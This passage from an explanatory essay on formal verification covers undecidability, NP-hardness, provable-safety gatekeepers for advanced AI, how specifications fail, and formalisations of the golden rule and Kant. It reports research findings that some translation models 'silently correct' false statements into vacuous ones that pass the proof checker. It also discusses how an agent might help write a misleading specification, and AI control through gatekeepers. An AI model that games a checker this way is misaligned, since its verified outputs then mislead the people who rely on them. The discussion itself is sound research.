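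Even if the model is perfect, a verification tool may fail to determine whether the controller satisfies its specification, and for some kinds of model no tool can do so in every case.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A similar argument applies to the passage. Suppose robot B is parked inside, and robot A's controller runs an arbitrary program P, then drives in without looking once P finishes. Robot A enters the occupied passage if and only if P finishes. A tool that could judge every controller correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

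The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. Every real controller has finite memory, so in principle a search of all its states would end. But n bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, so a controller with just 40 bytes, or 320 bits, could have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ of them, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Tools avoid listing every state by using formulas that describe enormous sets of states, or by finding an invariant. This is how Claude's proofs could cover more inputs than any computer could list.

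The original difficulty returns in models of physical motion because a single real number can store an unlimited count. Suppose a tank's level of 1 represents zero, ½ represents one, ¼ represents two, and so on. Halving the level adds one to the count, and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters, with rules that test whether a count is zero, are enough to simulate any computer program. An algorithm that could tell whether any given hybrid system ever reaches a forbidden state could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

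No real tank can hold a level that precisely, but the modelled tank can, and the tools analyse the model. Some restricted kinds of hybrid system avoid the problem. In a timed automaton, for example, the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate, and an algorithm can always decide which states are reachable. For richer models, a tool such as KeYmaera X may fail to find an invariant.

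### NP-completeness after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An algorithm can always decide whether a given ReLU network violates a property stated in linear inequalities, so the difficulty here is time. Verifying such networks is hard because they can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to find values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can evaluate this clause:

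c = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

The result is 0 if x₃ is true and the other two variables are false, which is the only way to break the clause. Otherwise, it is 1. A network can add up the results for m clauses, with extra neurons that lower the total if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The total reaches m only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always tell whether the total stays below m could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

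Finding an input that violates a network's specification is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, in this case by running the network once, and that a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem with quickly checkable solutions. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and whether one exists is the unsolved P versus NP question.

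Until October 2026, many researchers also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. OpenAI refuted it that month with a proof checked in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

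Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve this problem in less than exponential time". These theorems are still valid, but the hypothesis is false, so they no longer give any reason to think that the problem needs that long. The same applies to any lower bound for verification that relied on the hypothesis. Some of these bounds may still be true, but they would need a different proof.

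NP-completeness would still hold if the hypothesis were false, because its definition does not involve the hypothesis. An algorithm can also be faster than every exponential of this form and still be too slow to use. For 1,024 variables, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴, but a computer performing a billion steps a second would still take some 200 trillion years. Translating a network with n neurons into 3-SAT can produce far more than n variables, so a faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster verifier. Rice's theorem and the result about hybrid systems would be unaffected, since they do not depend on any unproved assumption.

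All these results describe the worst case. NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every network, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify. The neurons in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, yet three tools answered every question about these networks in the 2026 competition.

### Systems designed for proof

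In response to people who cite undecidability against verification, Omohundro argues that designers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. They can build systems they can prove safe, and reject any design for which they cannot find a proof.

Many of the controllers described earlier fit this advice, including the small decision-making programs that AJPF checks and BehaVerify's trees, which cannot loop forever within a tick. A designer who follows it would reject the controller that runs an unknown program P before driving into the passage, without needing to know whether P finishes.

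The same idea underlies proof-carrying code, in which whoever writes a program must also supply a proof that it meets the recipient's specification. The recipient only has to run a small checker on the proof. Finding the proof may take an AI system weeks, but the recipient doesn't have to trust that system or understand how it found the proof.

Designing a controller to be simple enough to verify is a good way around the limit set by Rice's theorem. It does less to close the gap between the model and the world, because engineers can change the controller but not how pedestrians or the weather behave. A controller this simple may also fly or drive less well than a trained network, which is the reason for the Simplex design.

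### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI systems more capable than people. In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that it is the only way to keep such systems under human control. Powerful AI would have to come with proofs that its code and hardware met requirements set by humans. The AI could write these proofs itself, because people would need to trust only the program that checks them.

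In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalised the idea. They combine a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. These correspond to the environment model E, the formula φ and the checking tool in the passage example. The guarantee may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

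Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive a guarantee. Omohundro replied that known physics completely covers everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules based on that physics.

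The fundamental laws provide less than the reply requires. Engineers calculate friction and airflow using approximations that suit one kind of problem, rather than working from particle physics. They usually rely on measured values and add safety margins for what the approximations miss. This works for bridges and aircraft because people have tested those approximations for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of how a society responds to persuasive messages, or of what a new molecule does in the body.

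Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much for AI. He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that verifying such networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that allows an action only if the AI supplies a valid proof that the action meets the specification. The monitors for language-model agents are modest versions of this, although they check the actions themselves instead of requiring a proof from the model.

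Hatfield-Dodds's second argument is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time listing specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't occur. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for machines that synthesise DNA, which he read as requiring the machine to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks such proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

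Omohundro answered that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would prove only that the machine makes nothing else. That proof is feasible because comparing a sequence with a list involves no biology. Harmless new sequences would also have to wait for approval. The two men agree that the proof ensures the machine follows the list, but that the list's safety depends on the board's knowledge.

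The deepest disagreement is about how people would use such systems. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI, because explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and people will therefore keep using learned systems. In this view, AI will also not remain just a tool, because anyone can ask it what action to take next, take that action and repeat, and a short loop of code can automate the process.

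Omohundro wants powerful AI to have no goals of its own and no freedom to act, and to accept only formal problems and return solutions with proofs. He concedes that people can easily turn such a tool into an agent, and sees this as a reason to protect computers, networks and machines with verified defences. Governments could enforce the restrictions more easily if dangerous AI needed enormous data centres, but he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may be able to cause harm. A gatekeeper constrains only the AI whose actions pass through it, and someone who runs a model on their own hardware can leave the gatekeeper out.

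Omohundro expected AI to make verified software easy to produce, and the projects since 2024 on open-source libraries and on Signal suggest that this is happening. He also argues that a complex system without a safety proof probably has flaws that a powerful AI could exploit. Anthropic's report that Claude's proof work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years supports this argument. However, these projects had an exact description of the processor to reason from. They provide no evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of the physical or social world, which was the critics' main doubt. A proof that an AI agent's actions do no harm anywhere would need a model of everything those actions might affect, while a proof that a program resists attack needs only a model of the program and its attackers.

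### ARIA's change of course

The largest publicly known attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed direction. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes the original plan. It was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers.

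Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for the change. AI progressed faster than the programme had expected, so ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million intended for fine-tuning models into tools for modelling and proof. Presumably special proof-writing models are hardly worth paying to train when general ones improve so quickly. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people use AI to build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

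The first applications are in cybersecurity, where computers already follow exact rules. Controlling physical systems such as energy grids is a later goal, and the thesis describes a Simplex-style design for this with guarantees for the whole system. ARIA also wants monitors that check whether the environment model still fits, as ModelPlex's do.

Ammann acknowledges that the new plan has its own weakness, because it assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly. How much they can do depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A proof checker catches an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it cannot detect a misleading specification that an agent helped to write. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as the search for proofs grows. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge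 cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

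## How specifications fail to say what was meant

If people come to place most of their trust in specifications, as Ammann expects, mistakes in them will matter more. Proofs and monitors cannot catch these mistakes, because they compare the system with the formula, not with what someone intended.

### What can go wrong in a formula

Suppose an engineer wants to ensure that robot A never gets stuck in the one-lane passage, and writes G (inA → F doneA), which means "whenever A is inside, A eventually gets across". The polite robots satisfy this formula because neither ever goes in. An "if–then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and here the condition, inA, is always false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The proof is valid, but it provides no evidence about how the robots behave inside the passage.

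A specification can also omit a requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. A language model generated a specification that requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but does not require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification therefore accepts [9] as an answer.

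Other specifications forbid acceptable conduct. "B stays out until A is done" prevents collisions but also rules out the harmless run in which B crosses first, so a verifier would reject a good controller that lets whichever robot arrives first go first. People often find this kind of mistake when they investigate why the proof failed. An overly strict assumption about inputs is harder to spot. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a sorted list of numbers. One faulty specification assumes that each number is larger than the one before, which excludes valid lists such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A proof based on that specification would succeed but guarantee nothing about lists with repeated numbers.

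Two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose one rule requires a waiting robot to enter within five steps if the passage is empty, and another forbids a robot to enter while the other robot is waiting. At the start both robots are waiting and the passage is empty, so no run satisfies both rules, and a tool can prove this. The conflict between the two rules of the air near an aerodrome is harder to find, because many runs satisfy both. A tool has to treat the situation as a game, as it does when computing a shield, and work out whether another aircraft can force a violation. The engineer still has to decide which rule should give way.

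Finally, a formula may depend on a word that has no formal definition. "Always, if a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes" is easy to write in temporal logic, but a trained network, rather than a formula, identifies pedestrians in the camera image. If the network misses someone in a dark coat, the condition is false, which makes the formula true. A monitor that relies on the same network then reports no violation, even if the car hits them.

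### How well people read and write temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how well people understand temporal logic. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the notation in a talk and the audience did not spot it, even though some of them knew the logic.

The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which the researchers used to design the later surveys. The participants in those surveys were 57 students, then 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, and then 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. They translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The translations had these error rates:

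| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas, the task on which a proof depends, was harder than reading them. The most common error was leaving out an "always". For example, "whenever red is on, blue is on from then on" is G (red → G blue), but someone who writes G (red → blue) allows blue to go off as soon as red does. When reading formulas, many participants misunderstood the operator U, "until". "Red U green" requires green to come on eventually, which is a liveness requirement, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought red could stay on for ever, which would make the formula a pure safety property.

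Some wrong answers were due to ambiguous English in the questions. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. The 57 students gave 18 answers that were correct for a reading the researchers had not intended. The researchers reworded the questions, and only one such answer appeared in the next round.

Checking a specification is harder than translating it, because the reader has to consider every run the formula allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits, so a formula can require a robot to stay 2 metres from an obstacle for the next ten seconds. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag, played on a grid against robots that never moved. Each situation came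 with a specification for one team's movements, and participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants did lean towards "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and then stopped.

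Participants did no better when the formula appeared in plain English or as a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Everyone was new to the task, so trained reviewers might do better. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers claiming that such formulas are easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

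### Language models as authors

Language models now write many specifications, usually with a proof tool to check the results. The tool rejects statements that are badly formed or that it cannot prove, which can lead a model to write a statement that passes instead of the one its user meant.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested this by giving models false statements to translate. They collected 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that people had checked, and altered each one to make it false. For example, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45, but the altered step gives it as 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned this into a statement equivalent to:

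For every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four of the specially trained translation models they tested did it often, and the one best at translating true statements did it most. The researchers think this is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

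Revising a formal translation until it compiles can make it unfaithful to the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and Lean would not compile the step as written. The system revised the translation until it compiled, which removed the error the student needed to see.

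*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how many translations compile without being faithful. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's error messages, translated statements from university textbooks. Of the 227 translations, 87.2 per cent compiled, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. (An earlier version of the study gave 89.5 and 60.5 per cent, which Tolmach and Klaus quote.) Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and a majority of them confirmed 54 as errors.

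One of these errors depends on a detail of Lean's mathematics library. The textbook states that a group of matrices, being closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The library assigns every matrix an inverse, using zero when the matrix isn't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity. A reader who knows the mathematics but not the library would probably miss this.

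Newer models make far fewer of these errors. A judge accepted 83 per cent of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced without tools. Two AI reviewers examined the two models' 54 rejected translations and classified only four as real errors, attributing the rest to the judge or to flaws in the textbook statements. However, the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted.

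Software requirements are usually longer and less exact than textbook theorems. Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers. Many of the tests came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Two other leading models achieved this on 51 to 58 per cent, and three open models on 21 to 26 per cent.

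A model that could solve a problem could not always specify it. GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. It was also poor at checking its own work, approving 49 of 191 wrong specifications.

Models that write a specification from existing code may copy its faults. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the requirements. The models were misled by the faulty code more often than they wrote specifications that were merely too weak. A proof that the code meets a specification containing the fault would certify the faulty behaviour as correct.

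Specifications may also describe a well-known design instead of the system in front of them. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can model real systems in TLA+, a specification language that Amazon and Microsoft use. According to Tolmach and Klaus, leading models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on matching the code. When the benchmark's team asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the specification from the research paper that introduced the algorithm. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

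### Road law as a specification

Legislators wrote road law for people, who use judgement to fill its gaps. In Britain, the Highway Code tells drivers not to cross a solid white line on their side of a double line. It makes exceptions, when crossing is safe, for entering a side road, passing a stationary vehicle, or overtaking a cyclist who is travelling at 10 mph or less. With some of the exceptions left out, this becomes:

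G (crossing line → safe ∧ (entering side road ∨ passing stationary vehicle ∨ passing slow cyclist))

The structure is simple, but an engineer still has to decide whether a bus that has paused at a stop counts as stationary. Defining "safe" is harder, because it requires solving most of the original problem.

Even a well-studied idea such as a safe following distance has competing definitions. The Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s (67 mph). *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses dangerous driving situations from an international standard in signal temporal logic. It uses the "responsibility-sensitive safety" (RSS) distance, which is the gap a car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

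Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to react, accelerating at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 metres before braking and 120 metres while braking, and the front car covers 56 metres, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a gap of 79 metres. The two-second rule requires only 60 metres, so a gap of 70 metres satisfies it but violates RSS. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the RSS distance falls to 19 metres and the two-second rule becomes stricter. Both formulas are precise, but a proof cannot determine which one captures what is meant by "safe".

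Rules also need priorities. If a child runs into the road, a careful driver may cross the solid line to avoid them. A specification that forbids both crossing the line and hitting the child leaves the car without an acceptable action if it cannot stop in time. Engineers could add another exception, but they would have to foresee every such case. They could instead rank the rules, as in the consequence engine. The controller would first minimise the risk to people, then the number of traffic rules broken, then the delay.

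Taken literally, this ranking lets even the smallest difference in risk override everything ranked below risk. A parked car usually endangers people less than a moving one, so a car that followed the ranking would never set off. Engineers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but someone has to choose the threshold.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an overall standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts apply a similar test in careless driving cases, asking whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. They make that judgement after the event, with evidence of the circumstances.

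The Act's standard cannot be a formula about single runs, because it compares the safety of vehicles over many journeys with that of a group of people. A single collision or careful journey therefore doesn't show whether a vehicle meets the standard. Checking whether it obeys every formalised traffic rule doesn't show this either, since a car could obey them all and still drive badly, or have good reason to break one. A manufacturer can prove that a controller keeps a stated distance and can measure its collisions per million miles, but a regulator must judge whether this evidence meets the standard.

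The details of the standard were still undecided in June 2025, when the Department for Transport began collecting evidence for the safety principles. At that time, the department planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the standard is enacted but not yet fully in operation in 2026.

### Finding the mistakes

Vacuity checks are the easiest remedy. For the formula G (inA → F doneA), the tool searches for a reachable state in which A is inside. With the polite robots, A never enters, so the tool warns the engineer. For Kimina's translation, a vacuity check would try to prove that no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. These checks need no information about what the author intended, but they catch only extreme cases. Wang, Jiang and colleagues examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted together with specifications written by language models.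 Their vacuity checks, which looked for impossible input conditions and for guarantees that any output would meet, flagged 104 of them. The specification that accepts [9] as the shortest list would pass these checks, because it rules out longer answers.

Deliberately changing a program can expose a specification that is too weak. For example, an engineer can make the program return an invented list of the right length, then run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is missing a requirement. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses a related method, adding test statements that the verifier ought to reject. Of 110 programs, four still had faulty specifications after ordinary tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the verifier wrongly accepted such a statement.

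Engineers can also mutate the specification to check how good their tests are. Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 altered specifications, each slightly too strict or too lenient, and their tests detected 82 per cent of them. The tests caught nearly all the changes that excluded valid inputs but none of the 72 that made the output requirements too strict. The expected outputs in the tests came from running a program, which in these cases happened to meet the stricter requirements. For example, if a program always returns the first of several equally short lists, its outputs can't reveal that a specification wrongly requires the first.

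A good way to settle an ambiguity in a specification is to show people a run that one reading allows and another forbids. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) gives a method for finding such runs. Its tool converts two candidate formulas into automata and combines these into a third, which accepts exactly the runs that satisfy one formula but not the other. It then shows the user one of these runs and asks whether it is acceptable, and either answer eliminates one of the formulas.

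For "blue will turn on", the candidates are F blue and ¬blue ∧ F blue, and a run in which blue is on from the start satisfies only the first. A person can answer a question about that run without reading either formula. Similarly, an engineer could ask a road-safety expert about the car that follows at 70 metres. This method combines choosing between several specifications with seeing example runs, and Siu and colleagues recommend both. The method cannot reveal a requirement missing from every candidate unless the run shown happens to violate it and the user notices.

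A second person or model can formalise the same text independently to provide another candidate formula. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system in which several language models each write a formula and a program compares the results as automata. If two formulas accept different runs, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous.

A reference specification may itself be faulty, even if an expert wrote it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared model-generated specifications with references from existing benchmarks, and used the disagreements to look for errors in both. They selected 61 of the 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers labelled 36 of these as probably defective. Restoring a missing guarantee in one reference made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed to match it.

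Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues note about their two judges, and people leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. Two engineers who independently formalise "get both robots across without a collision" might write matching formulas that both omit the requirement to stop if a person walks into the passage.

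## Writing the golden rule as a formula

Two engineers who formalised the golden rule separately would probably write different formulas, because "Treat others as you would want to be treated" doesn't specify whose wishes count, or whether the rule covers single acts or an agent's whole way of treating others. These formulas can conflict even in a simple case, such as two robots meeting at a passage.

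### Three versions and what they cost

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the golden rule and examines how much computation they take. In the own-preferences version, an agent checks, for each action open to it, whether having that action done to itself would go against any of its preferences. With n actions and p preferences, this takes at most n × p checks. Computer scientists write this as O(np), meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to np.

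In the version based on others' preferences, the agent checks each action against the preferences of everyone else. With o other agents, this takes O(npo) time. For two actions, five preferences per person and the world's 8 billion people, Stenseke calculates 80 billion checks, which a computer performing a billion a second would finish in 80 seconds.

The recursive version concerns an agent's general behaviour. The agent should apply the golden rule as it would want others to apply it. Stenseke gives no formula for the cost of this version, and the objections to the other two versions help explain why.

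Suppose the two passage robots work in a hospital. Robot A carries post, which can wait a few minutes, and robot B carries blood samples, which can't. Their senders have entered these facts as preferences. Both robots are waiting, and A can either enter or give way:

| A's action | Effect on B | Would A accept this effect on itself? | Would B accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | B waits a minute | yes | no |
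| Give way | B crosses at once | yes | yes |

The own-preferences version lets A enter, because A would accept the same delay. The others'-preferences version forbids it, because B would not. If B is the one choosing, the own-preferences version forbids B to enter, because B would object to a delay, and the others'-preferences version allows it, because A wouldn't mind waiting. The own-preferences version therefore lets a patient agent delay others and makes an agent in a hurry give way, which is the wrong priority for a hospital.

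Let accepts_A(x) mean that A would accept having action x done to it. For every action x, the two requirements on A are:

Own preferences: G (does_A(x) → accepts_A(x))

Others' preferences: G (does_A(x) → accepts_B(x))

The formulas differ by one letter. Both express safety properties, and once someone has filled in the table, a model checker could test either in moments. Neither is a sufficient specification, because if both robots carry samples, each formula forbids either from entering, and they stand still like the polite robots.

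Stenseke's counts also leave out most of the work. They assume that the agent already knows how each action affects each preference, which is a lot to know about other people's preferences, and they cover only one action at a time. A robot that chooses between two actions at each of 30 steps has more than a billion possible plans, and each further step doubles the number. Stenseke finds that most problems in ethics become intractable once they involve planning, uncertainty or learning, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That conclusion applies to machines that always find the best action, so an engineer can still check a simple rule on a small model.

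### The judge and the criminal

Immanuel Kant made the best-known objection to the golden rule. A judge does not want to go to prison, so one who followed the rule could not send a criminal there. This is a fair objection to the own-preferences version, which depends only on what the judge would dislike.

Stenseke motivates the others'-preferences version with a reply from Reinikainen, who argued in 2005 that an act must pass a "test of publicity", meaning that it must be acceptable from the imagined perspective of everyone it affects. But the criminal is among the people affected, and presumably doesn't want to go to prison. If one objection is enough to rule out an act, the others'-preferences formula also forbids the prison sentence. An engineer could instead add up everyone's preferences, so that the public's safety outweighs the criminal's wishes. The rule would then permit the sentence,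 but it would maximise total satisfaction and keep little of the golden rule. Reinikainen's test works better if "acceptable" means something that a person could reasonably agree to, and not simply what the person prefers, but a list of preferences doesn't show what someone could reasonably agree to.

According to Stenseke, the philosophers Stace, Wattles and Singer all reply that such objections apply only when people use the rule to judge specific acts. A judge can want all judges to sentence guilty people fairly, including one who might someday try her. The recursive version, which Stenseke takes from Wattles, is based on this idea. It also gives a sensible answer in the hospital, where someone who sends post today may send blood samples tomorrow, and so can want every robot to follow the policy "the more urgent load goes first".

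Stenseke gives two reasons why the recursive version is hard to analyse. First, an agent's general behaviour depends on everything it can do and understand, so an analysis for people would need a computational description of an adult human being. Second, the result depends on what the agent expects of others. For example, a completely selfish person who expects everyone else to be selfish can easily follow the rule by helping no one, because no one would help them.

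A short list of policies would make the recursive version manageable. An engineer could describe the eager, polite and urgent-first controllers to the hospital's staff and ask which one they would want everyone's robots to use. The staff would make the moral judgement by choosing a policy, and the engineer could then prove that the robots follow it.

### A controller with no interests of its own

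A robot that carries post has no wishes. If its list of preferences is empty, no action can go against them, so the own-preferences version permits everything, which is another case of vacuous truth.

Someone therefore has to fill in the list. An engineer could use the robot's operating costs, such as delays and repairs, but a sturdy robot could then bump a frail patient because the bump wouldn't damage the robot. Using the owner's preferences would probably prevent this, but the robot would then treat every patient according to one person's tastes. If the engineer corrects that by entering what the patients want, the robot is following the others'-preferences version of the rule.

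For a machine of this kind, the own-preferences version of the golden rule always refers to somebody else's preferences, and the engineer decides whose. Agent programs with inspectable goals have the same difficulty, because a goal such as "get across" describes a task, not what would be good or bad for the program.

### Gensler's forbidden combination

The philosopher Harry Gensler worded the rule more carefully: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." As jorndoe (2022) explains in *Gensler's Golden Rule*, a post on an online philosophy forum, this rule forbids combining doing something to another person with being unwilling to have it done to me if I were in the same situation.

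The words "in the same situation" solve the problem in the hospital example. They require imagining the post robot being held up while carrying blood samples instead of post, and whoever speaks for the robot would presumably be unwilling to accept that.

Gensler's wording also deals with Kant's judge, because the unwillingness it refers to is the judge's present attitude towards an imagined case. The judge might well be unwilling to go to prison if he were the criminal, but he can be willing now for a court to imprison him if he had committed that crime. With this attitude, he can pass the sentence without breaking the rule.

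The rule allows three of the four possible combinations:

| | Willing to have it done in the same situation | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Does it to another | allowed | forbidden |
| Does not do it | allowed | allowed |

A recording of a robot's behaviour shows how it treats others but not how it is willing to be treated. Suppose two post robots make exactly the same movements, and both delay a delivery of blood samples. The first robot's memory records that it is unwilling to be delayed when it carries samples, while the second's records that it is willing. Only the first robot violates Gensler's rule. Any formula that refers only to movements classifies both robots the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

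The attitude therefore has to be part of the state that the formula describes. If unwilling_A(x) means that A is now unwilling to have x done to it in B's situation, the requirement becomes:

G ¬(does_A(x) ∧ unwilling_A(x))

This is an ordinary safety property, and AJPF could check it in an agent program that stored its attitudes the way it stores beliefs. But a programmer could easily satisfy it by never letting the program record any unwillingness. A person can similarly satisfy the rule by changing their attitude instead of their conduct, since the rule allows someone who would honestly accept harsh treatment to treat others harshly.

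Gensler partly guards against this by advising people to find out how the act would affect others, and to imagine having it done to them, before testing for consistency. These steps concern how an agent arrives at its attitude, which the formula does not cover. A requirement on how a controller acts when two parties exchange positions would not refer to attitudes, but it would differ from Gensler's.

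### Olson's logic of universal law

Researchers have put more effort into formalising Kant's categorical imperative than into formalising the golden rule. Under the imperative's first form, an agent may act only on a maxim that it could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a private policy of the form "I will do this action for this purpose".

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic for this test. Olson stresses that the test differs from the golden rule because the agent considers whether it can imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts on the maxim, not whether it would *want* such a world. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Olson adopts the practical reading, under which a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it.

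Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and plans to borrow it from Jan with a false promise to repay. In the logic, her maxim is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

A substitution rule turns this into a universal law. The agent's name, and any other name in the purpose, becomes a variable that stands for everyone. Any name that appears only in the action becomes a variable that stands for someone. Karli's maxim becomes:

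∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

In words, the law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Jan does not appear in it because any lender would have served the purpose. In another of Olson's examples, Karli plans to kill Jan to get a job they have both applied for. Jan is part of the purpose in that case, so the law is that all applicants kill every rival they want to be hired over.

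The logic cannot find the contradiction in the false promise without some facts about the world. Olson supplies three:

- Somebody other than Karli wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets someone the money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

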